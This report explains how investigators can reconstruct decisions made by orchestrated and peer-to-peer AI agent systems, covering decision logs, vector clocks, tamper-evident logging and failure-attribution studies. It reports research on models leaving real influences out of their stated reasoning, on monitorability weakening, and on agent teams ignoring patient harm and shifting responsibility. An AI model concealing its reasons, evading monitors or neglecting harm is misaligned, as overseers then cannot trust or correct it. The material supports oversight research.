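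Researchers study this problem by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran experiments of this kind in 2025 on models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. For some kinds of hint, the models acknowledged the real influence in their reasoning only 25% of the time, according to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026). That paper also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the "thinking" they write first with the answer they then give the user. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer, while the reverse almost never happened.

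The second result matters more for decision logs. An orchestrator writes its log entries for other agents and people to read, which makes them more like answers than like thinking. An entry can therefore leave out an influence that appears in the orchestrator's thinking. A company that saves the log and discards the thinking would lose the better record.

It is hard to predict which influences a model will leave out of its explanation. In *Lie to Me* (2026), every model family tested acknowledged hints based on social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. A worker's confident "clear" might act as social pressure on an orchestrator. But *Why Models Know But Don't Say* puts sycophantic hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion, among those that models follow openly. *Lie to Me* also found that the percentages depended on the classifier used to identify acknowledgements,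 although the ranking of the models stayed the same. These experiments support the conclusion that models often omit real influences, but they do not give a rate that an investigator could apply to a payment decision.

Newer models may be making the problem worse. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The UK's AI Security Institute, where they work, includes understanding an incident after it happens as part of oversight in its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

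One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. Weighing up three one-line reports is much easier, so an orchestrator running on such a model could decide without written reasoning and compose the reason for the log afterwards.

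### What flawed reasons are still good for

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a standard format for agents to record their reasoning, accepts most of this criticism. An agent may rationalise after the fact, or fill the required fields with plausible but meaningless text. The paper replies that doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions are also self-reported, yet audits in medicine and law depend on them.

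The comparison is fair up to a point. Case notes are useful partly because an auditor can check them against laboratory results and question the doctor. An agent's reasons would be much less valuable without similar checks, and the paper does propose a separate record of the agent's traffic to compare them with. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar position on reading a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour. It describes the method as imperfect and possibly fragile, but still recommends investing in it alongside other safety methods.

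*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) shows how to use an agent's stated reasons with care. In thirty runs, an agent with a clearly specified purpose had to decide which customer records it could use, and it wrote 108 passages explaining why it would not use doubtful ones. The paper quotes these passages as evidence of how the agent behaved. It bases its conclusions on the logged actions and does not assume that the explanations caused those actions.

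An investigator of version A can also test the stated reason by rerunning the decision with the vendor agent's report changed to "not clear". If the orchestrator still pays, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

Even an unfaithful reason can show what information the orchestrator had. If the entry had read "the bank details have changed, but two reports are enough", the change might not have influenced the decision, but we could no longer excuse the orchestrator by saying the information never reached it.

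### Who writes the log

Some entries in a decision log come from the orchestrator, and others can come from the software around it, which Reid and colleagues call the harness. The harness turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back to the model, so every assignment, report and payment passes through it. It can therefore record them without relying on the model's description of them.

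In the log for version A, the plan and the stated reason can only come from the orchestrator. The harness can record the assignments, the reports and the payment word for word. This is especially useful for the reports. If the vendor agent had actually written "details changed but acceptable" and the orchestrator had shortened this to "acceptable" in its own log, the self-written version would put the blame on the wrong agent. Comparing the two records would expose the mistake at once. (It is a separate problem whether somebody could have altered the records later.)

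Software can also enforce rules on what agents write. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system for mathematical research whose task ledger has four fields: identifier, description, owner and status. Automated checks make sure that every pending item has an owner. The paper claims too much when it states that this design prevents agents from using vague language to fabricate progress. Software can require the bank check to have an owner and a status of "complete", but in version A both entries would be in order and the bank check would still be wrong.

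A record made by the harness has the opposite weakness. Solozobov points out that execution logs capture what an agent did but not why it had the authority to do it. He proposes, but has not built, a system in which agents record which mandate they were acting under and which constraints they checked, and tie each statement to evidence produced by software. For instance, the payment tool could compare the account on the invoice with the one on file and store the result before releasing any money. That result would then support or contradict an orchestrator's statement that the bank details were in order.

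Human approvals have the same gap. When a person allows or denies an action in Anthropic's service, the software records the decision and the action, and can add the time. It accepts an explanation only for a denial, so if a clerk approved the $48,000, the log would contain the approval but not the reason for it.

### Are all the decisions in one place?

*Emergence of Agentic AI* lists simpler auditing as a merit of central control. Roitman's claim that a hub makes all its decisions in one place is largely right for the final action. In version A, one line of the log shows which agent released the payment, while in version B an investigator would have to start with three votes.

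But paying the invoice was the last decision. The records and vendor agents made the earlier ones outside the hub, and the log contains only the results.

*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* says that pipelines are often easier to evaluate because they have clearer boundaries between stages and clearer requirements for what each stage must deliver. If so, the format of agents' reports may matter as much as having a central orchestrator. If the vendor agent had been required to fill in separate fields for the account on file, the account on the invoice, and whether they match, the change would have appeared in the orchestrator's log, and just as clearly in a message to two peers.

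A company can also take the decision away from the orchestrator. In dynamic workflows, a newer option from Anthropic, the main agent writes a program that runs the other agents and combines their results without the main agent's direct involvement. An investigator can read the exact rule in the program without having to trust anyone's stated reasons. By Solozobov's own scoring of different architectures, a system of fixed rules automatically produces five of the six kinds of evidence he considers necessary, and a multi-agent system produces none. If a program had paid the invoice because two reports were clear, the investigator would know why it paid, and would then examine the agent that wrote the rule and the people who let it do so.

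## Reconstructing what happened among peers

In version B of the invoice case, no orchestrator kept a decision log. An investigator has one log from each of the three agents and a line from the payment tool, which counted three votes to clear and released $48,000. To find out how the agents came to vote that way, the investigator must combine the three logs into one account, which takes more than sorting the entries by time.

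### Why peers leave no single account

Each agent's log covers only part of what happened. Reid and colleagues call this a distributed multi-agent state. In version B, the change of bank details appears only in the vendor agent's log, and only the records agent's log can show how that agent came to report an order that did not exist. An agent may also lack a full list of the others. In PANDA, Laws and Nita-Rotaru's peer-to-peer research system, each agent has its own register, which lists only some of the other agents.

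The clocks on the agents' machines can also easily differ by a few seconds, and agents can exchange several messages in that time. Timestamps from different logs can therefore put a reply before the message it answers.

The agreement may not be the work of any single agent. In a PANDA mesh, one agent writes the plan that survives the rounds of ranking, but it has read the other agents' proposals and may have borrowed from them, and it cannot adopt the plan alone. Similarly, no agent in version B chose to pay. Each chose how to vote, and the payment tool counted the votes and applied the company's rule.

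### Ordering events without a shared clock

The problem with clocks is much older than language models. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, solved it by leaving clocks out of the definition. He defined "happened before" with three conditions:

- If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
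- If *a* happened before *b*, and *b* happened before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*.

A process is anything whose events form a single sequence, such as one agent. Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. No chain of messages leads from one to the other, so neither could have affected the other. Concurrent events may be hours apart. "Happened before" means only that the earlier event *could* have affected the later one.

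Lamport also gave each process a counter. The process increases the counter between events, attaches its value to every message it sends, and on receiving a message moves its own counter past the attached value. An event that happened before another always has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that an event happened before another, because the two may be concurrent.

Vector clocks remove this ambiguity by giving every event a list of numbers, one for each agent. Several researchers invented them independently. Schwarz and Mattern (1994), in *Detecting causal relationships in distributed computations*, set out the rules:

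1. Each agent starts with a list of zeros.
2. At every event, it adds one to its own entry.
3. It attaches its current list to every message it sends.
4. When it receives a message, it adds one to its own entry as usual, then raises any entry that is lower than the matching entry in the attached list.

Each entry then counts how many of that agent's events could have affected the current event. An investigator compares two events' lists entry by entry. If no entry in the first list is larger than its counterpart in the second, and at least one is smaller, the first event happened before the second. If each list has at least one entry larger than its counterpart in the other, the events are concurrent.

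### Merging the three logs

Suppose that in version B the records agent's clock runs five seconds fast and the other two clocks are correct. Suppose also that the network delays the vendor agent's report to the budget agent, so that it arrives just after the vote. The vector clocks list the records, vendor and budget agents in that order.

| Agent | Event | Time on its own clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|---|
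| Records | Sends its report: clear, the invoice matches an order | 10:00:07 | [1, 0, 0] |
| Records | Receives the budget agent's report | 10:00:09 | [2, 0, 1] |
| Records | Receives the vendor agent's report | 10:00:11 | [3, 3, 1] |
| Records | Votes to clear | 10:00:13 | [4, 3, 1] |
| Vendor | Looks up the supplier and finds that the bank details have changed | 10:00:01 | [0, 1, 0] |
| Vendor | Receives the records agent's report | 10:00:03 | [1, 2, 0] |
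| Vendor | Sends its report: clear, the bank details are acceptable | 10:00:05 | [1, 3, 0] |
| Vendor | Receives the budget agent's report | 10:00:06 | [1, 4, 1] |
| Vendor | Votes to clear | 10:00:08 | [1, 5, 1] |
| Budget | Sends its report: clear, the funds exist | 10:00:02 | [0, 0, 1] |
| Budget | Receives the records agent's report | 10:00:03 | [1, 0, 2] |
| Budget | Votes to clear | 10:00:08 | [1, 0, 3] |
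| Budget | Receives the vendor agent's report | 10:00:09 | [1, 3, 4] |

An investigator who sorted these entries by time would make two mistakes. It would look as if the vendor agent cleared the bank details before the records agent reported anything, so the false report of an order could not have influenced that decision. It would also look as if the records agent voted five seconds after the others, perhaps knowing how they had voted.

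The vector clocks correct both. The records agent's report, [1, 0, 0], happened before the vendor agent's report, [1, 3, 0], so the vendor agent already had a false assurance about the order when it judged the new bank details. Its lookup of the supplier, [0, 1, 0], is concurrent with the records agent's report, so the false assurance could have affected how the vendor agent judged the change, but not what its lookup found. The three votes, [4, 3, 1], [1, 5, 1] and [1, 0, 3], are all concurrent with one another, so no agent could have copied another's vote.

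The reports from the records agent and the budget agent could each have influenced all three votes. The vendor agent's report could have influenced its own vote and the records agent's, but not the budget agent's, because [1, 3, 0] and [1, 0, 3] are concurrent. Even with perfect clocks, a log that recorded only sent messages would make it look as if the budget agent had read the vendor agent's report, because the vendor agent sent it three seconds before the budget agent voted.

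The investigator has to read the messages to assess any influence that vector clocks don't rule out. By Lamport's definition, the vendor agent's lookup happened before the records agent's vote and could have affected it. But the only message connecting the two events described the bank details as "acceptable", so the records agent never learned of the change.

The same procedure works for any group of peers:

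1. Collect every agent's log, along with the history of any file, message pool or tool that the agents shared.
2. Keep each log in its own order, and don't use timestamps to order events across logs.
3. Match the sending of each message to its receipt.
4. Calculate the vector clocks, if the agents did not record them.
5. Start from the final act, list the events that happened before it, and read the messages that connect them.

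Matching the messages is often the hardest step. Agent frameworks write logs in different formats, and the logs may not explicitly record which agents communicate with which, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*. In their tool, a language model proposes up to 24 relations between agents and cites log passages as evidence for each one. Fixed rules then reject any relation that the cited passages do not support.

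On 851 runs, a small model diagnosed failures almost as well with this recovered structure as with the true one (0.346 against 0.350, on a scale where 1 is perfect). But none of the runs came from a decentralised system, so the result provides little evidence about peer-to-peer systems. The tool also recovers only the general pattern of communication, not the order of individual events.

Schwarz and Mattern assume that processes communicate only by messages, but an investigator can account for a shared file by treating it as another process. Saving to the file then counts as sending it a message, and opening it counts as receiving one from it. In the AI Village incident, an investigator who had only the agents' chat could have missed the empty file's role.

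An orchestrator does not guarantee the right order either. Lamport describes a process that sends a request to a central scheduler and then a message to a second process, which reacts by sending its own request. The second process's request can reach the scheduler first. A central log therefore lists messages in the order they arrived, which may not be the order the workers sent them. This matters mainly when the workers communicate with each other.

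### Accountability without a centre

All this assumes the logs are genuine. If three companies ran the agents in version B, each would have a motive to edit its log once the $48,000 was gone.

In *PeerReview*, Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) design a system for networks of computers, or nodes, whose owners may not trust each other. They begin with a simple version in which every message passes through a trusted party, so all the nodes receive the same messages in the same order and can check one another's conduct. They consider such a party unrealistic and replace it with four mechanisms.

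**Hash chains.** Each node keeps a log of its inputs and outputs, including every message it sends or receives. Every entry has a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the entry and from the hash before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here H is the hash function, s is the entry's sequence number, t is its type, c is its content, and ‖ joins the pieces end to end. Altering an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it.

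**Signed messages.** The owner of a node could still alter an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. To prevent this, a node signs its latest hash and attaches it to each message it sends. The recipient logs the message and returns a signed receipt containing a hash from its own log. Each side then has proof of what the other's log contained at that moment. If the budget agent's owner denied receiving the vendor agent's report, the vendor agent's owner could produce the signed receipt. The receipt would also show that the report reached the budget agent after its vote.

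**Witnesses.** A dishonest node might keep two logs and show different ones to different peers. To detect this, each node is assigned other nodes as witnesses, and its peers forward the signed hashes it sends them to those witnesses. A witness then requests the node's log entries between the earliest and latest of these hashes. If any of the other hashes doesn't match the hash chain computed from those entries, the node has cheated.

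**Replay.** The witness also runs its own copy of the node's software, starting from a saved state. It feeds in the logged inputs and compares the outputs with those the node recorded. Any difference is proof of a fault, and the witness can send this proof to other nodes to check for themselves.

A node that stops answering is harder to judge, because a slow network looks the same as a refusal. The other nodes treat it as suspected until it responds.

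PeerReview offers two guarantees. First, if a node breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest node, every honest node will eventually have proof against at least one of the faulty nodes involved or will suspect it permanently. This guarantee requires every node to be honest or to have at least one honest witness. Second, honest nodes never obtain proof against another honest node or suspect one permanently. With full guarantees, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits the system to a few hundred nodes. It can grow much larger if the owners accept a small chance of missing a fault.

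PeerReview detects faults only after they have affected someone. Haeberlen and colleagues cite a cash machine paying out money as a case where accountability alone is not enough, and the same is true of paying a fraudulent invoice.

### Why replay fits language models badly

Replay works only if the software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Developers can often fix the seed, the starting point for these random choices, but the outputs can still differ. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a shared set of field names for recording what agents do, describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

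A witness that replayed the vendor agent's check might therefore get "not clear" when the agent had honestly produced "clear". PeerReview would treat the difference as proof of a fault, violating its guarantee that it never exposes an honest node.

Replay can also miss a real error, because it tests whether a node ran the software it was supposed to run, and that software may itself be faulty. If the vendor agent's instructions lead it to accept changed bank details, the witness's copy will probably accept them too, and the agent will pass its audit. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that their system enforces a protocol as written, even where that differs from what was intended.

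They also give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Its log could be consistent, and only a satellite image or another station nearby would reveal the error. The records agent's report has the same weakness, and the investigator has to search the order database to find that there was no order.

A partial solution is to log each of the model's replies as an input, like a message from another agent, and replay only the ordinary software around the model. A witness could then confirm that this software passed on the vendor agent's report unaltered and that the payment tool counted the votes correctly. This would not prove that the model's judgement was sound.

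An investigator could repeat the vendor agent's check a hundred times. If the model cleared the bank details in three runs, the original error was probably a rare slip, but if it cleared them in 97, something is wrong with the model or its instructions. The test requires the same version of the model, which the provider may have since replaced. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a developer requested and the model that generated the response, and the investigator needs the second.

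Hash chains, signatures and witnesses' checks for double logs do not depend on determinism, so even without replay they can establish which agent sent each message, to which other agent, and where the message falls in each log.

### What current tools record

Within a single company, the usual tools come from ordinary software engineering. W3C's *Trace Context* defines a standard header that carries an identifier from one program to the next with each request. According to Openlayer, which sells monitoring software, the header also passes between agents that communicate through A2A (Agent2Agent, an open protocol for agents built by different teams), so their records share one trace identifier. An investigator could then retrieve all the records related to one invoice in a single search. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for running agents on the Kubernetes platform, proposes also carrying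 the identifier of the user who delegated authority, which would help tie an agent to its principal.

A trace identifier shows which records belong together. When one agent saves a file and another opens it an hour later, the second agent doesn't receive the identifier unless somebody stored it with the file.

Investigators also need an identifier for each running agent. Reid and colleagues want these identifiers to distinguish between otherwise identical peers. A PANDA team, for instance, can give the same subtask to several agents at once, accept the first successful response and cancel the rest. Laws and Nita-Rotaru give each agent its own signing key, which an existing member certifies after checking the newcomer's identity outside the system. This also stops an agent with a bad record from returning under a new name, if members check carefully.

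OpenTelemetry's conventions have fields for an agent's identifier, name and version and for the conversation it took part in. The identifier is required only "if applicable", and the definition doesn't specify whether copies of an agent need separate identifiers. Software records the text of messages only if a developer turns that on, perhaps because messages often contain private data. With the default settings, an investigator of version B might learn that the vendor agent ran, which model it used and how much text it produced, but not what it reported.

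The conventions are also unfinished. In May the database company Greptime (2026) noted that they still had "Development" status, although a recent version had added a record for a whole workflow. They moved to their own repository in June, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that it had no official release as of August 21. Older and competing sets of field names are still in use, so an investigator may have to translate one agent's records before comparing them with another's.

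A2A deliberately limits what one agent can learn about another. Google's 2025 specification includes the principle of "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate without sharing their internal thoughts, plans or tool implementations. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the caller receives a card describing the other agent, an identifier for the task, and the states the task passes through, such as "completed". The caller also receives the task's output. If another company ran the vendor agent, the invoice company would have the report that the bank details were acceptable but no record of the lookup.

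Companies can agree to share more. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an optional extension that returns a list of steps, each recording a call to a tool or to another agent. If the other agent also supports the extension, its steps can appear inside the first agent's list. With the extension, the lookup would be visible, but only if the vendor agent's owner had chosen to support it.

For handoffs, Reid and colleagues recommend a readable record of the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context, to help human reviewers follow a run without opening every message. To rebuild the order of events, reviewers would also need a message identifier and a separate entry for the receipt in the record.

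They also recommend testing the records by having reviewers take a sample of finished runs and try to reconstruct what happened and why, what evidence the agents used, and where someone could have intervened. The company measures how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took, which handoffs they missed and how confident they felt. Confidence is worth measuring separately from accuracy, because a reviewer who sorted the invoice logs by timestamp could be very confident in the wrong explanation. A company could plant errors in some runs so that it knows the right answer in advance. For version B, a good test question would be whether the budget agent had read the vendor agent's report by the time it voted.

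### How much of the difficulty is missing records?

When one company runs all the peers, it is probably hard to establish what happened mainly because records are missing. The company can copy every message, receipt and tool result to a single recorder, a trusted party that PeerReview had to do without. The agents are still peers, because the recorder makes no decisions. An investigator of version B would then know more than an investigator of version A who had only the orchestrator's log, which did not include the vendor agent's lookup.

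When several companies run the agents, each can refuse to share its records, and signing records does not prevent a company from omitting a lookup. An orchestrator that delegates to outside agents has the same problem. The problem may be more common in peer-to-peer systems, which are often designed for independently owned agents.

Some of the difficulty would remain even if the record were complete, partly because there is more to read. Ten workers that deal only with an orchestrator have ten lines of communication, while ten peers that can all message one another have 45. Reid and colleagues warn that reconstructing what a whole system did can overburden a reviewer even when every individual action is logged and readable. Companies could measure the extra burden by giving reviewers complete records of the same task, done once with an orchestrator and once by peers, and comparing the reviewers'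 results.

An outcome among peers also has more possible influences. In version B, two of the three reports could have affected every vote, and an investigator cannot tell from the order of events which of them did. To find out, the investigator would have to change a report and rerun the votes. In some cases, no single change would have prevented the outcome.

A complete record would also lack a reason for the payment, because none of the three peers had to decide whether to pay. Each could give a reason only for its vote to clear. An orchestrator could give a reason for the payment itself, which an investigator could test, although it might not be the real reason. The peers' reasons for their votes would be no more reliable.

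## Where errors tend to arise in each structure

An investigator with a complete record still has to decide where to start reading, and knowing which agents usually go wrong would help. Several research teams have counted errors by agent or by arrangement, but their results differ on whether failures in a hub come mostly from the orchestrator or from its workers.

### Orchestrator or worker?

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, built four orchestrated systems: one to write research reports, one to write code, one to browse the web, and one to answer questions from news and a store of linked facts. The orchestrators ran on GPT-4o and the workers on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They labelled the failures by hand and attributed only 32.4% of them to workers. The orchestrator's share of failures was lowest in the web-browsing system, at 63.8%, and highest in the question-answering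 system, at 79.0%, where the orchestrator often failed to reconcile conflicting reports. Orchestrators also lost track of a task's progress, and then repeated themselves or stopped too early.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, found nearly the opposite in Microsoft's Magentic-One. Three experts read the logs of its failed runs and named one agent and one step responsible for each failure. They attributed more decisive errors to the web-browsing worker than to any other agent, including the orchestrator. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 220 failed runs, 91 of them from Magentic-One. Agents that worked directly on websites, files or code accounted for roughly half of the failures or more, and orchestrators and planners for 18–29%.

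The labels matter more than the design of the systems, which probably explains little of this because Zhu and colleagues modelled their coding system on Magentic-One and gave it similar workers. They used two labels, which counted planning and routing errors against the orchestrator and tool-use errors against the worker. Neither label fits the vendor agent's error in the invoice case, where the agent looked up the supplier correctly but misjudged what it found. An annotator who reserves "tool use" for tools that fail might count that misjudgement against the orchestrator.

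Zhang and colleagues asked instead which mistake was decisive, and chose the earliest if there were several. Suppose a web-browsing agent reports last year's ticket price and the orchestrator accepts it without checking the date. Under this rule the worker is responsible, because its mistake came first and correcting it would have been enough. Someone looking for the weak point in the system might reasonably blame the orchestrator for not checking. (The rule doesn't always favour orchestrators, since a bad plan comes before anything a worker does.)

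Both kinds of label involve a lot of judgement. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure of 15–30% of their labels. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, annotators working separately reached an agreement score of 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

The tasks differ too. The Magentic-One runs all used two sets of questions, GAIA and AssistantBench, many of which require web searches. A worker that does most of the work has the most chances to make a mistake. Zhu and colleagues used both sets but added others, including tests of programming and of reading text in images. As one would expect, their workers' share of failures was highest in the web-browsing system, but it was only 36.2% even there, so the tasks cannot be the whole explanation.

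Some of an orchestrator's errors also start with its workers. Zhu and colleagues point out that an orchestrator can often recover from a worker's mistake by changing the plan, but that the extra reasoning puts more pressure on the orchestrator. They think this partly explains why its share of failures looks so high. One of their other experiments supports this. They measured how uncertain an orchestrator was about which worker to call next, using entropy:

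H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that the orchestrator will choose worker i. H is zero when the choice is certain and largest when every worker is equally likely. The researchers fitted a curve to the changes in H over a run, and one of the curve's parameters measures the size of the early swings. This parameter fell from 3.16 to 0.49 when they replaced the workers' reports with correct ones, and rose to 9.85 when they added misleading signals. H measures uncertainty rather than error, but bad reports did make the orchestrator's job harder.

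In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed strong and weak models in the same hub. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator outperformed weak workers under a strong one in all three model families they tested. This fits the Magentic-One results, although the task was again web research.

Where to start an investigation therefore depends on the task. If the run relied on websites, files or databases, the investigator should probably start with the worker that handled them. If the hard part was dividing up the work or combining conflicting reports, it makes more sense to check the orchestrator's plan and final decision first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* also found that failures in Magentic-One, and in a hand-built coding agent, were concentrated in the early steps. It attributes this to orchestrators making their main planning and assignment decisions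 at the start, though a worker's first search also comes early.

These figures should matter little once there is real evidence. Suppose one investigator relies on Zhu and colleagues and starts with odds of about two to one that the orchestrator was at fault, while another relies on *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and starts at about three to one that a worker was. They then find a log entry that is ten times as likely to appear if the worker was at fault. Both now conclude that the worker was probably at fault, the first at odds of five to one and the second at thirty to one. The starting odds matter mainly when the evidence is thin, and an investigator then has no good way to choose between two studies that disagree.

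### Failures outside the agents

Sometimes the fault lies with neither the orchestrator nor a worker. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) tallies the outcomes of 9,016 tasks that an orchestrator sent to other agents during a test of web research.

| What happened to the task | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent completed it | 7,849 | 87.1% |
| It ended in an error | 634 | 7.0% |
| It was still running when the orchestrator gave its final answer | 498 | 5.5% |
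| No agent ever picked it up | 35 | 0.4% |

About 95% of the errors came from outside service providers. Only 32 tasks failed because of something the agent did, such as using up its allowed turns. An investigator can quickly check which assignments came back, and doing this first avoids blaming a worker for a provider's outage. If a task was unfinished, its worker may have been doing nothing wrong, and the investigator should ask why the orchestrator answered without waiting.

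### The typical failure of each arrangement

Liu and colleagues, whose tool MAScope infers from a log how agents communicate, found that each of the four arrangements has a characteristic group of failure types. They took the types from an existing list of fourteen. Their main dataset has 851 runs.

| Arrangement | Typical failure | Runs in the main set |
|---|---|---|
| Layered chain | Information loss: an agent withholds a fact or ignores one it received | 256 |
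| Central hub | Poor verification: the hub's test of success no longer fits what its workers are doing | 165 |
| Peer-to-peer | Stalled coordination: agents wait for each other or stray from their roles | 0 |
| Shared message pool | Drift in meaning: later readers reinterpret what earlier agents wrote | 430 |

One such failure occurred in a message-pool run in which the agents were building a program to transfer files. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and for checks on incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and these were accepted as correct in the next review. The last exchange makes sense on its own, so an investigator would notice the problem only by comparing it with the original request.

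To test whether arrangement and failure type were related, Liu and colleagues used a chi-squared test. It compares the number of failures observed in each cell of a table, O, with the number expected if the arrangement made no difference, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Liu and colleagues obtained a test statistic of 409.9, with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ that chance alone would produce a value at least that large. They report 39 degrees of freedom, but the correct figure is 26. Degrees of freedom are the number of rows minus one, multiplied by the number of columns minus one. With fourteen failure types, 39 would be right for four arrangements, but the data covered only three because there were no peer-to-peer runs. The probability they printed matches 26 degrees of freedom (39 would give about 2 × 10⁻⁶³), so the error seems to be only in the reported 39, and the association between arrangement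 and failure type stands.

Two other problems are more serious. The test assumes independent observations, but one run can have several failure types, so the true probability is less extreme than the reported one. Each arrangement in the main set also comes from a single framework: ChatDev for chains, Magentic for hubs and MetaGPT for message pools. The differences could reflect how MetaGPT works, or the tasks people gave it, and have little to do with message pools in general.

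The evidence on peers comes from two supplementary sets. One has 961 runs, 507 of them peer-to-peer, in which the researchers planted faults. The other has 408 runs, divided equally among the four arrangements and all built in one framework, which avoids comparing different software. Most of these runs also contain planted faults. Liu and colleagues report that the typical failures were broadly the same across all three sets, but the researchers' choice of faults partly determines which failures turn up. Stalling is therefore a reasonable thing to check for in peer systems, but these runs don't reliably measure how often it happens.

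Knowing the arrangement helped models diagnose failures. The researchers measured this with Macro-F1, which combines the share of diagnoses that were right with the share of real failures found, and averages the result over the fourteen failure types so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A small model scored 0.173 from the log alone and 0.350 when it was also told the arrangement. A larger model improved only from 0.372 to 0.399, perhaps because it could already work out the arrangement for itself.

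However, along with the arrangement's name, the researchers gave the small model a description of the arrangement's usual failures and the frequency of each type in 400 other runs. Since each arrangement in the main set was represented by a single framework, the model may have benefited from knowing how a particular framework, such as MetaGPT, usually fails. On the 961 runs with planted faults, which used different frameworks and were more than half peer-to-peer, its score rose only from 0.304 to 0.321. A human investigator should probably expect a similarly modest benefit in an unfamiliar system.

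### Do errors spread further among peers?

An error matters more if other agents build on it. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. They gave every system the same tools and a similar computing budget. In the "independent" teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the peer-to-peer teams, agents debated until they reached consensus. The hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let workers send each other some messages directly.

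| Arrangement | Error amplification in the trace | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Peer-to-peer | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Central hub | 4.4 | 53.7% |

The middle column is an estimate, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work came from failures of coordination. It doesn't mean that independent agents gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates they report suggest even lower ratios, from 0.98 for peers to 1.18 for independent agents.

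Peer systems had much higher amplification than hub systems but failed slightly less often. In the study's statistical model, which controlled for other features of coordination, amplification had no significant effect on success. The figures are therefore weak support for the idea that a hub prevents wrong results. But they suggest that an investigator of a peer system will find more wasted or repeated work in the record and will have to decide how much of it mattered.

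Kim and colleagues also counted four types of error. A context omission is a failure to use something the agents had already established.

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent agents | Peer-to-peer | Central hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Context omission | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
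| Coordination failure | None possible | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Orchestrated teams did slightly better than peer-to-peer teams on three of the four error types. Both did better than independent agents on every type except coordination failure, which cannot arise among agents that never communicate. Being checked by another agent seems to matter more than whether that agent is in charge. Coordination failures were most common in hybrid teams, at 12.4%. Since most deployed systems mix arrangements, investigators should pay particular attention to points where an orchestrator's instructions could conflict with a direct message between workers.

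### When nobody checks the whole

Most of these studies look for something an agent did wrong. Some of the worst failures happen because no agent did anything. Social psychologists have long studied diffusion of responsibility, in which people in a group are less likely to step in than they would be alone, and Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the same behaviour in AI agents. (Other researchers use the phrase for an outcome that several agents could each have prevented, which is a separate matter.)

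The main team had one manager at the hub and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager received the whole task, split it into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message each other, but all the agents could open the shared files and run programs. Only the coders could edit the files.

The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The agents had to choose between safety and cost because no program could meet both goals. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which brought the average to $1,445 even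 with no unnecessary treatment.

Teams generally chose less safety than a single agent running on the same model, as measured by the percentage of sepsis cases each caught.

| Model | Gap between team and single agent, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

To find out why, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than a single agent. Across the five models, at least one agent noticed the harm in only about 27% of team runs on average. Agents that noticed sometimes said that fixing it was another agent's job, or argued that it didn't need fixing.

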